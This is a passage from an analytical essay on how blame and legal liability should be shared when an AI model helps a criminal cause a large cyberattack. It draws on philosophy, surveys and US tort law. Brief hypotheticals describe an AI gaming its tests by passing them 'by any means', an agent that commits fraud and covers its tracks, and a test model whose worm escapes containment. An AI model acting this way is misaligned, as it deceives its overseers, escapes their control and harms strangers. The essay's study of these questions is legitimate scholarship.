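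Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite having taken every reasonable precaution (unlike Nagel's driver, who hadn't had his brakes checked). It would be unfair to blame him, but if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't stop in time. Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. If I fail to take my children to the beach today, I should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after he has hit one, and answering to the family is part of the next best way to act on it.

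On this view, many people are answerable when a self-driving car crashes, including the engineers, testers, safety consultants, regulators and owner. In the invented case, F is clearly answerable. Whether C and P are too depends on whether they had an obligation to guard against misuse of the model. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has some such obligation, which seems doubtful for a company that sells the same chips to weather forecasters. S is also a difficult case if its legislature never discussed AI, because Kiener sets omissions aside.

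Kiener admits that abundance creates a problem for the victims, because they can't question thousands of people and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. One solution he suggests is for people to come forward and take responsibility, which gives everyone else permission to start with them. F could do this by promising before release to answer for whatever its model does. The problem also seems smaller than Kiener suggests. He accepts that some people have stronger obligations to answer than others, so the victims have a good reason to go to F before they go to the firm that cooled P's servers.

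Kiener's argument doesn't fully answer Matthias, though, because someone can be answerable without being to blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they have done, it is unclear why we would need blame as well. I doubt the victims would agree if F told them it had skipped the tests to save a week. Kiener allows for blame when an investigation finds fault. When it finds none, his argument still shows that many people owe the victims an explanation, but Matthias may still be right that none of them deserves blame.

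### "My part made no difference"

Suppose 1,000 investors each gave F $100,000 towards its $100 million training run, and F could have trained nearly the same model for $90 million. Each investor can truthfully say that the run would have gone ahead without her money.

When she invested, however, she probably didn't know how many others would. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that her money would decide whether the run went ahead, investing added $100,000 to other people's expected losses, as much as she put in. Her investment could therefore matter morally even though it was unlikely to change the outcome. But this reply doesn't work for an investor who knew that F already had enough money.

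Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers" example, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, suggests a reply that does not depend on chance. A thousand torturers each used to torture a different victim by turning a switch 1,000 times. The victim could not notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he was in agony. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the 1,000 victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

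The torturers are obviously still acting wrongly. One explanation is that pain can get slightly worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer does a tiny harm to 1,000 people, much as each of Glover's bandits takes one bean from every plate. Parfit thought the torturers would be acting wrongly even if this explanation failed, since an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On his view, a supplier that sold F one chip in every 10,000 can't settle whether it acted wrongly just by noting that its chips made the model imperceptibly better at hacking. It also has to consider what all the suppliers did together. Unlike the torturers, though, the supplier may have had good reasons to think the whole enterprise was harmless.

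Parfit's principle needs a way to decide whose acts belong to the set, and lawyers have developed one. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, but it gives absurd results when there are more causes than necessary. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire counts as a cause under this test. In 1985 Richard Wright, building on Hart and Honoré, proposed testing instead whether an act was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first fire, a wooden house and dry weather were together sufficient to destroy the house. The wooden house and dry weather alone were not, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire was a cause for the same reason.

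The test also works for F's investors. F needed $90 million, and any 900 of them together supplied that much. An investor's money is necessary to a set made up of her and 899 others, so she helped to cause the training run even though F could have done without her. She would not have helped to cause it if F had left her money in the bank. The test also excludes a rival developer whose similar model the criminal would have used if F's hadn't existed. Kiener likewise excludes backup causes, and says that only those who actually bring about a harm are answerable for it.

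The test identifies only who contributed. It would include the power station that supplied P, the teacher who taught the criminal to program and perhaps the criminal's parents. But it does mean that F's investors, and anyone else whose help was not needed, cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no part in what happened.

### Measuring a contribution

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure degrees of responsibility in 2004. If an actor was one of the causes of an outcome, the actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor alone. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other voter's choice was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If she wins by 6 to 5, each of her supporters has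 a degree of responsibility of 1.

Suppose F asks five states, including S, for permission to train its model, and all five agree. If permission from any one of them would have been enough, the training run would have depended on S only if the other four had refused, so k is 4 and S scores 1/5. If F needed permission from all five, perhaps because each controlled a different part of the supply chain, S could have stopped the run by itself, so k is 0 and S scores 1. The other states score the same as S in each case.

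| Permissions F needed | Other states that would have to refuse (k) | Score for each state | Sum of the five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows that the scores aren't shares of a fixed total. When every state has a veto, each is fully responsible for the training run, and none can reduce its score by citing the others' responsibility. Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, likewise says that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". For example, two assassins who each fire a fatal shot are both fully guilty.

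The first row fits less well with that principle. Zimmerman would say that all five states are fully responsible, whereas Chockler and Halpern give each a score of only 1/5. S could even reduce its score to 1/6 by persuading a sixth state to give permission, and it would be strange if spreading the practice made S less responsible.

Philosophers can't settle how to divide responsibility just by being more careful about causes. Sara Bernstein holds that responsibility should be proportionate to an agent's causal contribution, but she points out that theories of causation rank contributions differently. Two assassins whose shots were both needed contribute more than two whose shots would each have been enough if causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, but less if it means transferring energy to the victim. Chockler and Halpern's measure is based on difference-making,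 and it is useful for showing who could have prevented an outcome and how much help they would have needed.

It also leaves out most of what we usually consider when we blame someone:

- **Knowledge.** A state that had read every warning scores the same as one that had no reason for concern. Chockler and Halpern deal with this partly through a second measure, which they call blame. It averages the responsibility score over the situations that the actor thought possible. If S thought there was an even chance that it was the only state giving permission, and otherwise expected all five to do so, its blame for the training run is (1 + 1/5) / 2, or 0.6.
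- **Power.** The formula counts each change of mind as one change, whoever makes it. But if a refusal by the largest of the five states would have led the others to refuse, it had far more control than a small state whose refusal nobody would have noticed.
- **Profit.** One state may have collected billions in tax from F while another got nothing. The one that profited may not have contributed more to the attack, but it has a stronger duty to help the victims.

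The score also omits purpose, which Lepora and Goodin include in their account of complicity, and it depends on how we count actors. If the four other states form a bloc that votes as one, only one change is needed before the outcome depends on S, so S's score rises from 1/5 to 1/2 even though its own decision is the same.

### Can a group be to blame?

Perhaps we should blame the company instead of dividing responsibility among individuals. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis rejected this kind of view as barbarous, because he thought nobody could be responsible for what someone else did. But Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can hold views and make decisions that don't simply match those of its members. Suppose F's three directors agree to publish a model only if its safety tests are reliable and it passed them, and they vote on the two questions separately.

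| | Are the tests reliable? | Did the model pass? | Should F publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the three directors answers "yes" to each question, so F publishes the model under its own rule, although two of them think it shouldn't. Pettit thinks a group like this can be to blame even when its members have good excuses. If we could blame only the members, people could set up organisations that did terrible things and left nobody responsible.

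That seems right about companies, but it doesn't excuse the directors. Two of them believed publication was dangerous and went along with a voting rule that allowed it. Blaming F as a company doesn't replace blaming its directors. Blaming the company can also mislead, since the people who later suffer for its disgrace may be junior staff who had no vote.

"The AI industry" can't be to blame in this way, because it has no procedure for making decisions. The same is true of five states that have never coordinated their policies. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that people who aren't yet an organised group can still be responsible for failing to form one. If several passengers on a train see a man being strangled and could easily overpower the attacker together, they can't excuse themselves by saying that none of them could have done it alone. Similarly, if the five states could have agreed to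 refuse F and never tried, each bears some responsibility for not trying, which its score of 1/5 doesn't include.

### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young thought that some wrongs have no culprit in the usual sense. Her main example was the sweatshop. Shoppers want cheap clothes, brands compete on price, factory owners would go out of business if they paid more, and poor governments fear that the factories will leave. According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026), Young argued that each party can plead ignorance, orders from above or competitive pressure, and that some of these pleas have merit. If we look only for someone to hold liable, we may find nobody and leave everything as it was.

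Young therefore added a second kind of responsibility, which she described in her social connection model. Everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they have done anything blameworthy. They can carry out this responsibility only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they gain from the system, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise. Chockler and Halpern's formula leaves out two of these factors, power and gain.

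On Young's view, we can ask C to help make AI safer without first getting it to admit wrongdoing, because it earns a great deal from the AI race and can influence its customers. This makes cooperation easier, since companies that fear blame tend to focus on their legal defense. Young's model suits the race between developers better than it suits the attack. The race resembles the sweatshops she wrote about, in that each participant can plausibly say that the others leave it little choice. The attack has a culprit, and F may have been negligent, so it also calls for ordinary blame and for compensation to the victims. Young meant her model to supplement this kind of liability.

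Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily. If C has a responsibility today to help reform the industry and does nothing for ten years, it will then be to blame for having done nothing. Young wanted to avoid blaming people because blame makes them defensive, but a responsibility has little force if nobody can ever criticise you for neglecting it.

Buddeberg extends shared responsibility further, drawing on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel held that all of us, because we can discuss reasons with each other, share responsibility for noticing problems, debating them and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. Buddeberg concludes that everyone living with AI has this responsibility, and that it includes asking whether the present rules are just. She adds that the responsibility varies with people's power to act. Without this qualification, a pensioner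 who had never used a chatbot would be as responsible as F's chief executive.

### Who do experts think should act?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For the risks they knew about, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

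The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, though the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. The paper calls the responsibility of infrastructure providers, a group that includes companies like P, comparatively low, but also says they bear moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

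The experts were worried. If organisations carried on as they were, they thought on average that there was a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Practical, cost-effective precautions would lower this to 12%. (The $20 billion attack in the invented case falls into a gap in their scale, which has "severe" losses ending at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones starting at $100 billion.)

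The survey by Saeri and colleagues is good evidence of what AI risk specialists think, although 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned about AI. It can't show who is to blame for a past harm, because the experts rated responsibility for addressing risks, which is mostly forward-looking. Saeri and colleagues defined this responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so an expert could give a government a 5 because it has the power to act, without thinking it had done anything wrong. They also grouped suppliers of computing power with suppliers of data, and left out investors.

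Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more evidence wouldn't necessarily have resolved them. Whether a data-centre company should answer for distant harms depends partly on how much we think distance matters, and philosophers disagree about that. Even if all 272 experts had agreed, they could have been wrong, and their expertise was in AI risk rather than ethics.

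### How ordinary people assign cause and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a powerful AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a user asks it for money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

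The results depended heavily on who chose the crime. When Brown told the system to break into the accounts, participants gave him an average blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the system chose the crime, he got 50 and the AI 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. In a third experiment, an AI asked Brown to make money quickly and he decided to rob the bank. His average score was over 90 and the AI's was under 30. Participants blamed the AI when it chose the crime, but they blamed a human more for the same choice.

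The fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the developer. In one version, the developer had learned from tests before release that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Brown again ordered the hacking.

| Average score | User | Developer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the loss | 86 | 78 | 54 |
| To blame | 88 | 78 | 49 |
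| Could foresee it | 71 | 81 | 53 |

The developer did nothing on the day of the crime, yet participants rated it nearly as much a cause as the man who ordered the hacking, and thought it was better able to foresee the result. In the other version, where the developer had failed to test the system properly and Brown made his vague request, participants rated the developer about as much a cause as the AI that chose to commit the crime. These results count against the prediction that people will see no human cause behind an autonomous machine's actions. Most participants seem to have rejected F's likely defence that somebody else's later choice broke the causal connection to the harm.

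The fifth experiment gives a good reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to who is responsible. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same vague request as before, but his average blame score was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The two groups came from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. But nobody becomes less blameworthy just because an AI is divided into two parts. If people do react this way, a company could reduce the blame its customers receive, or perhaps its own, by describing its product as more components.

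Participants also learned from the stories exactly what everyone did and knew, which real victims rarely find out, and no story included a government, an investor or a chip maker. Judgements like the participants' may still influence juries, since courts often rely on common sense about causes. But hindsight also distorts common sense, as the flood experiment showed.

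## What legal standard applies to the developer?

If the victims of the attack sued firm F, they would probably sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for a wrong without having a contract with the wrongdoer. In the United States, tort law consists mostly of rules that judges in the 50 states have made case by case, though legislatures can change them. The victims would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that F failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to others. Under strict liability, F would have to pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, although most legal scholars who have written about AI would prefer something stricter.

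A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damage. F wins if any one of them is missing.

### Did F owe the victims anything?

The victims never dealt with F, but that doesn't matter if they suffered physical injury or property damage. A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains.

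The duty is much narrower for financial loss and emotional injury. Suppose the cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of machinery, and the other $15 billion of losses was stolen money and lost business. The victims might recover nothing for the $15 billion, however careless F had been. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole". One of his examples is an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer has lost only money, so existing negligence law may not require anyone to compensate her. He proposes that courts extend the duty by borrowing from criminal law and the law of deliberate wrongs, so that developers would have to take care not to release AI agents that do things a person could not legally do.

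Courts also refuse to recognise some duties because they don't want to expose ordinary business to lawsuits. Car dealers can foresee that some customers will drive badly, but American courts have held that dealers needn't check whether customers have a licence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued for a similar limit in AI, under which liability could arise only from products built for particular needs, not from the underlying models. Ramakrishnan thinks this limit is indefensible, but he concedes it is unclear how much developers should have to pay for other people's misuse, even under negligence.

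### Was F careless?

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sank. Three years later Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. Under the formula he used, the owner would be negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

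For F, P × L is 1/200 times $20 billion, or $100 million. Suppose a precaution costing $60 million, perhaps longer testing and better safeguards, would have removed 80% of the risk. It would have avoided $80 million of expected loss, so F was negligent not to take it. A further precaution that cost $30 million and halved the remaining risk would have avoided only $10 million of expected loss, so F could reasonably decline to take it.

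These results depend on figures that nobody has. If the chance of an attack was less than about 1 in 267, the $60 million precaution would have cost more than the expected harm it prevented, and leaving it out wouldn't have been negligent. No expert could reliably tell a risk of 1 in 200 from a risk of 1 in 300. The burden should also include what other people lose. If the safeguards made the model refuse innocent programming questions, and users lost $50 million of value as a result, the total burden would be $110 million, and F could leave the safeguards out without being negligent.

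Jurors therefore rarely do the arithmetic. They decide what a reasonable company would have done, based on evidence from each side. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, courts would expect anyone who builds AI models, from a hobbyist to a paid expert, to know the commonly used techniques, but not to adopt the latest research before it is well established.

Voluntary safety standards can therefore acquire legal force without a legislature voting on them. If most frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and F doesn't, a court will probably treat the omission as strong evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that breaking a safety statute is even stronger evidence, and some courts treat it as conclusive. But following the rules doesn't guarantee that F will win. In a 1932 case, two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and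 lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Likewise, F can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals skipped the same test.

Some scholars would rather judge developers as courts judge doctors, by the customary practice of the profession. This would make the outcome of a case easier to predict, but it seems a poor fit for companies that are racing each other, because the race affects what becomes customary.

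A company's own safety policy is weaker evidence than an industry standard. If F had promised to test every model for hacking ability and then skipped the test, the victims' lawyers would tell the jury. But American courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, since that would penalise companies for promising more than the law requires. Because the policy can still be used as evidence, F's lawyers may advise it to promise less. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes recognising a duty to document safety practices, disclose them for independent scrutiny and follow them, which would remove some of this discretion.

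### Did the carelessness cause the loss?

The victims also have to show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened if F had taken care. They may not even find out that the criminal used F's model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login was stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

If they do find out, the victims' case still depends on how much risk the neglected precaution would have removed. The $60 million precaution would have stopped four attacks in five, so it would probably have stopped this one. But suppose that precaution hadn't been available, and F had neglected a weaker one that would have removed 40% of the risk. Leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula, because it would have cost $30 million and avoided $40 million of expected loss. Yet it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack that happened, so the victims would lose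 on the usual standard of proof.

F could also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another model, since open-weight models had probably caught up by the time of the attack. A court might accept that the victims would have suffered the same loss even if F had taken perfect care, or it might reject the argument because the other model was only a backup that the criminal never used.

### Does the criminal's choice protect F?

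Hart and Honoré thought that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation, but American courts have moved closer to Feinberg's view. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, misuse by a third party now tends to protect the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. F would have trouble showing that, because experts have warned about AI-assisted hacking for years and many frontier developers have acknowledged the danger.

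But foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have openly protected manufacturers from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. Gun makers are the best-known example, and their treatment varies widely from state to state. F might therefore owe compensation to a hospital in one state but not to an identical hospital in another.

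The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct careless. If a man hands a loaded gun to a child and she drops it on her foot, he isn't liable in negligence for the broken toe, because the danger of giving guns to children is that they may shoot someone. If F skipped a test of hacking ability, this rule wouldn't help F if a criminal then used the model to hack, but it would if he used it to write a convincing begging letter.

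Finally, negligence requires actual damage. Many philosophers think F wronged people by exposing them to the risk, but in the 199 cases out of 200 in which no attack occurs, those people generally have no negligence claim. Some real harms don't count as damage either. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference, which harms a whole society without injuring any particular person or damaging anyone's property.

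### Negligence before release

A careless decision during training can make the developer liable for harm that happens later, though nobody can sue until someone has been hurt. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' examples, researchers assessing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company may be liable for failing to contain the model properly, even though it hadn't released anything.

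Internal deployment is similar. If F uses a thousand AI agents for its own research and one of them attacks a stranger's servers, the stranger can argue that F should have restricted the agents' internet access. F may not be able to defend itself by showing that it had assigned an engineer to supervise them. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest warns that legal duties to supervise AI may demand more attention than a person can give, so that merely running the system becomes a breach. The supervisor then becomes a "liability sponge" for faults in the system. It would seem fairer to examine F's decision to give one engineer more agents than a person could supervise.

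Weak security can also be negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that courts must consider the risk that insiders, criminals or hostile states will steal a model's weights, just as they consider the risks of releasing it. American courts have disagreed on a similar but more ordinary question, whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car is liable when a thief takes it and runs somebody over. F is in a weaker position than the driver because it knows that criminals value its weights for what they could do with them. But hostile intelligence services steal from companies with excellent security, so the theft doesn't prove that F was careless.

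### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it would deprive people of useful things. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He finds it very implausible that the developer should have to pay merely because its tutoring made the theft possible, as it would if developers were strictly liable for all misuse.

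Suppose F earns $10 million from a coding tutor, its users gain $30 million of value beyond what they pay, and a few graduates are expected to do $20 million of damage. The tutor does $20 million more good than harm. Under strict liability, F would expect to lose $10 million on it and would withdraw it. Under negligence, F can keep offering it, because doing so is reasonable as long as there is no cheap way to keep out the people who would do the damage.

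An English judge gave the traditional answer to this argument in 1880, after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. He thought the public was better off without an engine that didn't earn enough to pay for the damage it did. Ramakrishnan replies that this assumes owners collect all the benefits of what they do. Vaccine makers don't, and liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

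Supporters of strict liability also suggest that governments could subsidise whatever benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would keep the coding tutor available. If F received a general grant for building AI, it could still withdraw the tutor, because the tutor would lose money with or without the grant. The government would need to subsidise each useful ability separately, and so would need to know a great deal about how people use the models.

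The range of uses matters too. The maker of an AI system that only drives cars can foresee most of the ways it might hurt people and insure against them. F's model can teach, diagnose, write software and discuss suicide, so neither F nor an insurer can list everything that might go wrong. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to make manufacturers of sound components strictly liable for other companies' defective products, partly because the risks of those products are hard to insure.

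These are good reasons not to make F pay for every crime a user commits, but they are less convincing for a $20 billion attack. F can describe that danger in advance and test for it, and a model's ability to carry out such an attack isn't a side effect of teaching people to program.

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be hard to prove, and proposes what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the parents could take their case to the jury based on the chatbot's behaviour alone, without first identifying what the developer did wrong. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. A court might define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that violates society's clear expectations of safety or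 the developer's own intentions for the model.

The doctrine would greatly help F's victims if the model launched the attack by itself. If a criminal told the model to attack, it is less clear that the model malfunctioned, especially if F published the weights and the criminal first removed the safeguards. The victims would then have to prove in the ordinary way that F was careless in publishing them.

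### The case for strict liability

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) objects that courts applying negligence examine too little of a defendant's conduct. If a driver runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the journey was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, by asking whether F used established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built such a model while those techniques were so limited.

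Strict liability would make F consider that question itself, because it would expect to pay for any risk that remained after it had taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose it took the $60 million precaution, cutting the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000. The remaining expected loss would be $20 million, which F would ignore under negligence but count as a cost of releasing the model under strict liability. Weil adds that people outside the market particularly need this protection. F's customers can switch to a competitor if its model harms them, but strangers whose hospital loses power don't have that option.

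Weil also thinks strict liability works well when people disagree about the danger. If F puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 2,000 and state S's officials put it at 1 in 20, they will struggle to agree on a safety rule. Under strict liability they needn't agree, because F can act on its own estimate and must pay if the attack happens. Kevin Frazier objects in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because people don't yet fully understand the technology and judges without technical expertise could end up shaping its development. Weil answers that the government's lack of expertise is a reason to favour liability, since it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that know most. This seems right if F has enough money to pay for the harm it causes, but in the invented case it doesn't.

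Judges impose strict liability for a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Renee Henson argued in 2024 that this rule should cover catastrophic harm caused by AI models. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify if AI systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. But judges are reluctant to add to the list, and they typically apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

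Ramakrishnan also questions how a court would decide which abilities a rule for abnormally dangerous abilities covers. The rule would presumably cover a model that can cripple a power grid unaided, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. He thinks a court could only decide by asking how much risk each ability creates and what might justify it, which is roughly what a court does under negligence. Defenders also use such models to find and repair weaknesses, so a rule that ignored this use could leave everyone less safe. These objections seem stronger for hacking than for an ability to design new pathogens, which few people need for legitimate work.

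Weil helped to write a more limited proposal, a Rhode Island bill. It would make the developer pay for harm caused by an AI system if the conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The victims can't recover from the user, who had no way of knowing, and they may be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill wouldn't cover the attack in the invented case, because the user intended it, but it might well have covered the loss if F's model had attacked on its own initiative.

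### Treating the model as a product or an employee

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defects. It is stricter than negligence in some respects and similar in others. For a faulty design, for example, victims must often show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative, which is much like showing that it was careless. They may also be able to argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

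American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The newsletter Fathom says negligence generally applies to intangible services, and many courts have recently applied it to apps and algorithms. Even if F's model is a product, product liability mostly covers things that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that it won't cover internal deployment, theft of the weights or many open-weight releases. F's victims might therefore be unable to use it if F gave the weights away or a criminal stole them.

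Ramakrishnan also worries that products liability would lead jurors to concentrate on the finished model and what its consumers could expect from it. In this case, though, F's most important mistake may have been skipping a test, and the victims weren't the model's consumers.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, such as an employer for a delivery driver's carelessness. Some scholars would treat AI agents as employees. But F's victims would first have to show that the model had committed something like a tort, and the law has no standard for how carefully an AI system should behave. Human drivers give us a rough idea of careful driving, but if a model is compared only with other AI systems, it could be far safer than any person and still count as careless because a rival model is slightly safer.

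Applying vicarious liability would also require deciding who the model's employer is. F trained the model, but if the criminal was giving the instructions, he looks more like its employer than F does. Vicarious liability would then let the victims recover from the criminal, the only person they could already sue.

### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

None of these rules requires deciding whether an AI system has intentions of its own. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that the question is unnecessary because people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using an AI system. Even when a system learns without labelled examples, somebody chose the mathematical objective it learns to satisfy. He divides these choices into five layers.

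| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective the system learns to satisfy | Investors and the developer |
| 1 | Training data, design and corrections | The developer |
| 2 | The audience, instructions and safeguards | Whoever deploys the system |
| 3 | The particular request | The user |
| 4 | How to respond when things go wrong | Users and operators |

Courts would then ask three questions about each party. Was the choice this party's own conduct, and how specific was the intention behind it? Did the choice cause a foreseeable kind of harm? What share of the responsibility should the party bear? Hilbert thinks judges already ask these questions under different names, so courts don't need a new branch of law.

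He explains the first question by comparing a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can only land on six chooses the result, but someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. F chose the training that made words like those that helped the criminal more or less likely, but it didn't choose the words themselves. It can therefore be reckless or negligent about them without having intended them.

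Under this scheme, the criminal at layer 3 bears most of the responsibility in the invented case, because the criminal's intention was the most specific. F is responsible at layers 0 and 1 for building a model that could attack, and at layer 2 if it chose to publish the weights. Hilbert would reduce a developer's share when somebody else removes its safeguards. He also suggests that clear warnings could move responsibility from the developer of an open-weight model to the people who deploy and use it. That seems fair when the user gets hurt, but it is less fair to strangers, who never saw the warning and had no chance to refuse the model, especially if F knew how easily anyone could remove the safeguards.

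Putting investors next to the developer at layer 0 is also odd, because most of F's 1,000 investors had no more say in the training objective than its customers did. Chip maker C, data-centre company P and state S don't appear, although each could have prevented the training run.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) casts doubt on how far human intentions explain what a model does. A modern AI system's goals result from how it generalises from its training data, the rewards it received, its instructions and its surroundings, and nobody will know precisely what those goals are. A developer may reward a model for solving problems and produce one whose goal is to pass tests by any means. Hilbert answers that people can be liable for a foreseeable category of harm without intending any instance of it. This is a good answer, but it makes liability depend mostly on foreseeability, as it does in ordinary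 negligence.

Hilbert's most useful suggestion for victims is to presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable type of harm. The company would then have to prove that it took adequate care and had no reasonable alternative. Without this presumption, an outsider can hardly show which of F's design decisions led to the attack, because the model has billions of parameters. The presumption goes further than Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine because it could apply even when the model did exactly what a criminal asked. It might also expose F to a lawsuit over every crime committed with its coding tutor, so a court would need some way to dismiss weak claims early. Hilbert has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

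### Why F might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan thinks liability gives developers a dangerous incentive not to test their models. If F tests its model and finds that it can hack, the report will be the victims' best evidence. If F never runs the test, the victims have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have run it and that it would have revealed the danger. Suppose F's lawyers think the victims would succeed at this only half the time, but would almost certainly win if the report existed. Skipping the test would then roughly halve the damages F expected to pay for releasing a dangerous model.

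Negligence law somewhat discourages this, since failing to investigate can itself be careless. Once most companies run a particular test, F takes a large legal risk by skipping it. But the deterrent works poorly for a danger nobody has studied, because no customary test exists and F can plausibly say it had no reason to look. Such dangers may be the most important ones to find in frontier models.

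Strict liability should weaken the incentive, since F would have to pay regardless of what it knew. But it wouldn't remove the incentive, because F's reports could still help victims prove the model caused their losses. Ramakrishnan doesn't think better liability rules can solve the problem. He wants governments, or independent experts with legal powers, to make sure developers investigate the risks before anyone gets hurt.

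### Growth that was early but not careless

Suppose F did everything a reasonable developer would have done. It tested the model, took the $60 million precaution, guarded the weights and released the model in stages, but the attack still happened. Critics say F built the model too soon, before anyone knew how to make such systems safe.

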